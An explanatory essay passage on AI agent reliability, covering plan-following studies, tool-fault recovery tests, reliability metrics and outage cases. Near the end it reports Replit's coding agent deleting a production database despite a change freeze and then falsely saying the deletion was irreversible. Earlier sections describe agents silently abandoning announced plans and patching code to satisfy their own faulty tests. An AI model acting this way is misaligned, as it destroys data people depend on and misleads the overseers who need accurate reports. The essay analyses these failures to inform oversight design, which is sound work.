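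Waymo cut back its service when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of incidents, records that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 AM. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. That is far fewer than December's hundreds of long stops, but the events differ too much for a fair comparison, and forecasters had predicted this storm.

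An earthquake gives no such warning, and it could cut power, damage roads and bring down the mobile network all at once. If the network failed, an alert based on incoming requests would be useless because the requests wouldn't arrive. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. He has also suggested that Waymo run mock disaster drills and invite city officials. In a good drill, Waymo would cut the connection to a large group of cars at once, without telling the assistants beforehand, and measure how long it takes before an ambulance can get through.

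## Whether language-model agents carry out the plans they declare

Engineers decide in advance how a driverless car will stop, whereas a language-model agent usually writes its own plan, in ordinary sentences, just before it starts work. Anyone can read the plan and use it to organize their own work. For example, if a coding agent writes "create a test that shows the bug, then fix it", a tester can arrange to use that test on two older versions of the software. But the program that runs the agent often contains nothing that makes the agent follow its plan.

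### Why the plan only advises

Many agents work in a loop that engineers call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting:

1. The model reads its context, which holds the task, the plan and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It chooses one action, such as opening a file or clicking a link.
3. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and chooses again.

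An agent's plan is a few lines in the model's context. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe it as advisory, because the model chooses each action from everything in the context at that moment. An error message from the last step may affect the choice more than a plan from forty steps ago, and the context keeps growing as messages and file contents are added. In Bratman's account, people rely on intentions because the default is not to reconsider them. The agent has a written intention but no such default, since it makes a new choice at every step.

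### Matching actions to declared steps

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often language-model agents keep to their plans. They tested three fairly small open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for a task, then worked through the usual agent loop with the plan in its context. A separate program compared the plan with the actions. A run passed if every step the program could check appeared in the declared order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

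In one household task, for example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited a second countertop before it found a mug, and still passed. Most runs did not:

| Share of runs that kept the declared order | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
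| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma kept the order in only 12.1% of its runs on software bugs.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten and 6% of longer plans. Part of this fall occurs because one missing step fails the whole plan. If an agent had an independent 81% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would keep about 39% of plans averaging four and a half steps and 15% of plans with nine. Someone who needs only one step of such a plan could therefore rely on that step much more than the table suggests.

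The same arithmetic doesn't fully explain Gemma's results on ALFWorld, though. Gemma carried out 50% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, well below the predicted 36% or so. The tasks with longer plans were probably harder, and some agents may have run out of actions because each run was limited to 24.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.31 and 0.34. If a customer and an operator disagreed about whether an agent had kept to a plan written in everyday language, both might have a reasonable case.

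### Building the plan into the program

The alternative is to take the order of the steps out of the model's hands. Oota and colleagues wrote four programs, which they call executors, that each enforce one kind of plan:

- Predefined: the model writes the whole plan, and the executor runs it without changes.
- Sequential: the executor runs one step, and the model may then revise the rest.
- Hierarchical: the model splits the task into subgoals, and the executor hands each to a worker.
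- Search: the model writes up to four plans, the executor tries each from a fresh start, and a judging model picks the best result.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of tasks solved was:

| | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the context only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% |
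| Model chooses the executor | 72.1% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline gains, from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%, compare the plain loop with whichever executor performed best on that benchmark. An operator wouldn't know in advance which executor that would be. When the model chose the executor itself, the gains were about half to two-thirds as large, and its choices suited individual tasks no better than picking executors at random in the same proportions.

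The search executor's 92% also depends on restarting. It tried an average of 3.3 plans per household task, each in a fresh copy of the house. Extra attempts explain only part of its success, because three runs of the plain loop followed by the same judge still scored 12 to 38 points lower, depending on the model. But an agent that books real hotels can't reset its bookings between attempts, so the hierarchical result of 84% is a better guide to what it might gain.

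The predefined executor best suits people who rely on the plan, because it can't change the plan after announcing it, but it helped DeepSeek least. Most of the improvement came from executors that let the agent revise its steps, divide up the work or try several plans, and some of these make the announced plan less dependable. The sequential executor completed every step in its plans on ALFWorld, but it can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes, so the agent may not have done what it first announced.

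Enforcing the order of steps also does not ensure that the agent finishes them. DeepSeek completed every step of its predefined plans in 59% of household tasks, and every step of its hierarchical plans, which were about twice as long, in 37%. In the remaining tasks, it ran out of allotted actions. The last step of a hierarchical plan therefore usually did not happen, even though the agent did nothing out of order, so a person waiting for that step could not have relied on it.

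Reading the plan carefully beforehand wouldn't have helped much to predict success either. A judging model rated each household plan from 0 to 3, and its ratings were barely related to success (a correlation of at most 0.18). It rated DeepSeek's sequential plans higher than its search plans, but the sequential plans succeeded far less often.

### Following a plan for fixing bugs

Sometimes an engineer writes the plan and the agent only has to follow it. Liu and colleagues studied this arrangement in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. They used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases:

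1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduce: write a test that shows the bug.
3. Patch: change the code.
4. Validate: test the change.

The study compared the standard plan with seven other settings. One had no plan. Two left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added one (running existing tests or summarising the changes). Another put the patch before the reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan to the model every five steps.

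Their compliance score combines three fractions:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds of activity in the run.

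In one of their examples, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had looked at the code, then navigated, patched and validated. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Navigation came too late, but the other three phases are in the right order, so order is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the score is

$$(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

If it also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention, fidelity falls to 4/5 and the score to 0.84.

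The compliance score is lenient. A run that navigates, patches and stops has skipped half the plan, but still gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. That run would have failed the strict check that Oota and colleagues used. An average compliance score of 0.9 may therefore describe fairly similar behaviour to their finding that 12% of bug-fixing runs kept the planned order.

Compliance fell by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents spent most of their effort there repeatedly navigating and patching, and often never reached validation. This comparison covers only 31 bugs, because Liu and colleagues excluded bugs that none of the four models could fix under the standard plan.

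Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised the number of bugs fixed for all four models, but compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and barely changed for the others. The reminders seem to have helped mainly by bringing agents back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. They are an easy way to get more bugs fixed, but are unlikely to help much when a tester is waiting for the agent to carry out a particular phase.

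### Habits that predict better than the plan

Agents given no plan still followed much of the standard one. Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases in order, while the DeepSeek models tended to navigate, patch and stop. When its plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

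Someone who had watched Devstral-small for a week could therefore predict the order of its work better than someone who had read only the reordered plan. Similarly, a controller can use airline crews' habits, but not their rules, to predict what the crews will do after an unstable approach. However, a model's habits last only until its developer or operator replaces the model, whereas a plan can carry over to the next one.

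Habits can also break down when the instructions change slightly. Asking for a summary of the changes at the end made little difference to three of the models. But in 413 of its runs, DeepSeek-R1 produced commands that the program couldn't read, and its success rate collapsed. Someone relying on the plan couldn't have predicted this from its wording.

### Is leaving the plan a fault?

The standard plan generally helped. Every model fixed fewer bugs without it, and a plan with a phase missing was generally worse than no plan. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs also followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones, while the other two models showed no significant difference. This correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments, because an easy bug may make it easier both to follow the plan and to succeed.

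But without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it. Many of these fixes were luck, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, but between 4 and 16 per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for that. In the cases they inspected, the model following the plan had written a faulty test and then repeatedly changed its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. They add that the model may have seen the correct fix in training.

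Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should monitor compliance but not try to maximise it. That is sensible for an agent working alone. When other people plan around its work, it matters which step the agent dropped and whether they heard about it. Skipping the reproduction test does no harm if nobody wanted it. But if a tester had planned to run it on two older versions, the tester now has no test to run, even if the bug is fixed. Neither study's score distinguishes these cases, because neither gives an agent any credit for announcing a change.

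A reasonable design would let the agent depart from its plan but require it to publish the new plan first. The surrounding program could compare each action with the published plan and hold any that doesn't fit until the agent has revised the plan. A drone operator's software does roughly the same when it files new volumes of airspace for a drone that has left its old ones, but it files them after the departure rather than before.

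Such a monitor would work better for broad phases than for detailed steps. When two of the bug-fixing researchers labelled 320 actions by phase, their labels and the automatic ones agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. People judging whether household runs had followed their detailed plans agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.35. The tasks differed, but an agent that announces "navigate, reproduce, patch, validate" is plausibly easier to check against its plan than one that announces twelve specific actions. The broad plan also gives others less information to use in their own planning.

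### Tools that fail openly and tools that fail silently

None of these experiments deliberately broke anything while the agent was working. Yuan and colleagues tested travel-planning software on disruptions, such as an unavailable flight, but the disruption was known from the start. A working agent often has to discover for itself that something has gone wrong.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either open (the tool returns an error) or silent (it returns a normal-looking answer that makes no sense), and either temporary or permanent. The test inserts faults at chosen points, so every model gets the same ones.

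The test has three measures. Success is the share of tasks completed correctly. The recovery rate is calculated only from runs in which the agent met the fault, and is the share of those in which it responded properly by trying again, using another tool or stopping when the task had become impossible. Recovery cost measures wasted effort. An agent that makes eight more calls when four would have finished the task scores 0.5, and a failed run scores 1.

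Averaged over nine models, all of which had a warning in their instructions that tools might fail, the recovery rates were:

| Fault | Example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open, temporary | "Service temporarily unavailable", once | 81% |
| Open, permanent | "Tool permanently removed" | 38% |
| Silent, temporary | A negative price, once | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | Tokyo's weather whenever the agent requests Beijing's | 18% |

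Agents dealt well with temporary faults that were explicitly reported. They were much worse at noticing silent faults that produced nonsense, even though Zhu and colleagues designed these faults so that common sense or simple logic would reveal them.

Silent faults undermine the duty to notify, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Suppose a tool silently returns wrong data on 5% of jobs, and the agent catches a quarter of these and never raises a false alarm. Among the jobs on which it reports no trouble, 3.8% are still wrong, so a relying party learns very little from its silence.

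### What a warning changes

The models in ToolMaze include some much stronger ones than those in the studies of plan-following. This table gives the share of tasks that each completed, with the faulty runs averaged over the four kinds of fault:

| Model | No fault | Fault, no warning | Fault, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% |
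| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 31% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 31% | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42% | 17% | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when nothing went wrong, but when it had no warning, faults reduced its success more than any other model's. An operator who chose an agent by its score on undisturbed tasks would therefore have picked the model most affected by unexpected faults.

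The warning was an instruction to check whether each result was coherent and usable, and to stop and report any step that no tool could accomplish. It nearly doubled the success of Claude Sonnet 4.6 under faults. With open, temporary faults, that model's success rate rose from 49% to 75.5%, almost its level without faults, so it had already been able to recover but often hadn't. With silent, temporary faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 7% to 43%. The smaller models gained much less, which suggests that the warning helps mostly when a model can already check its results.

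Agents were particularly bad at stopping when a task became impossible. In 100 of the tasks, the broken tool had no substitute, so the agent should have stopped and reported the problem when the tool failed permanently. Without the warning, the nine models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of these cases. Their standard instructions may partly explain this, because they told the agent to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping. With the warning, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 1% to 27%. If an agent has no such instruction, a person waiting for its work may not learn that the task has become impossible.

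Agents did far better when a single tool could replace the broken one. Without the warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of these tasks after an open, permanent fault. It completed 38% when the replacement was a different chain of several tools, and 28% in longer tasks with several such choices. Anyone relying on an agent should therefore expect more from one that has an obvious backup for each tool.

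Larger models may not solve this by themselves. Among the six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success on undisturbed tasks but only a 5-point rise in recovery. Six models is a small sample for such a trend, and they come from different developers. The two Qwen3.5 models did about equally well on undisturbed tasks despite differing more than tenfold in size, so something other than size must explain much of the pattern.

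OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these tests, and those may notice more silent faults. Because a few lines of warning produced such large gains, the figures also apply only to a model together with its instructions, which an operator can change in an afternoon.

### Consistent actions and honest confidence

Someone who can't trust an agent's plan might still rely on its record or its stated confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of this kind and applies them to 15 models on two benchmarks.

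To measure the consistency of action sequences, they run the same task several times and count how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one run's list of actions into another's. For each pair of runs, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

and they average this over all pairs and tasks. If one run searches for a flight, compares prices, books and sends an email, and another leaves out the comparison, one edit separates them and the score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If the second run instead sends the email before booking, the lists differ by two edits and the score is 0.5. A companion measure compares only how often each kind of action occurs, so it would give that second pair full marks.

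This measures repeatability, so an agent that departed from its announced plan in the same way every time would score perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety may be welcome in creative work, where operators can leave this measure out.

One measure of robustness to faults divides an agent's success rate with faults, such as timeouts and error responses, by its success rate without them, and caps the result at 1. Applying the same calculation to the ToolMaze results gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ratio of 0.28 without the warning and 0.55 with it. The ratios for GPT-5.5 are 0.45 and 0.62. ToolMaze's silent faults lower these ratios, so they aren't comparable with scores from a test that uses only open faults. The ratio also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds without faults, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time with or without them gets a perfect 1.

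By "predictability", Rabanser and colleagues mean something narrower than how well others can foresee an agent's actions. They mean whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it says it is 80% confident. Calibration alone isn't enough, as three invented agents show. Each succeeds on 70% of its tasks, and the score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure):

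| Stated confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.70 |
| Always 70% | 0.79 |
| 95% before each success, 20% before each failure | 0.99 |

The agent that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a supervisor who has time to check only a third of its work decide which third to check. The last agent is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful to that supervisor.

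Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration during disruptions. Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence before every job, succeeds on 95% of ordinary jobs and 45% of disrupted ones, and meets a disruption one time in ten. It succeeds on exactly 90% of jobs overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is twice as high as it should be for disrupted jobs. Confidence in success also doesn't indicate which route the agent will take. A truck could rightly be 95% sure of collecting its container and still go to a different crane than planned.

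If agents reported their confidence honestly and separately for each thing others rely on, they could make the kind of promise that Durfee and Singh describe, with a deadline and a probability attached. But Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose noticeably while overall reliability improved only slightly. They say consistency and predictability need the most work. Models from the leading companies scored about the same, so switching supplier would not have helped much.

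### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a working service depends on. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it did so despite instructions forbidding it. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had reportedly ordered a freeze on all changes. By his public account, the agent then told him that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

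An instruction not to touch the database, like a plan, is only one part of the text in the agent's context, and the rest of that text also affects what the model does. Blocking the agent's deletion commands at the database would have enforced the freeze regardless of the model's output. The executors in the household tests similarly enforce the order of a plan through the program instead of the prompt. A single incident can't show how often agents break such instructions, but even a low rate is a good reason to withhold permission to delete when one mistake can destroy a company's data.

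A customer who believed the agent's answer about recovery might have spent days rebuilding records by hand, or told users that their data was gone. An agent that has just done something it shouldn't have may also have a poor record of what it did, which is why designers of sagas keep the log outside the model. It is safer to check the backups directly before acting on what the agent says about them.
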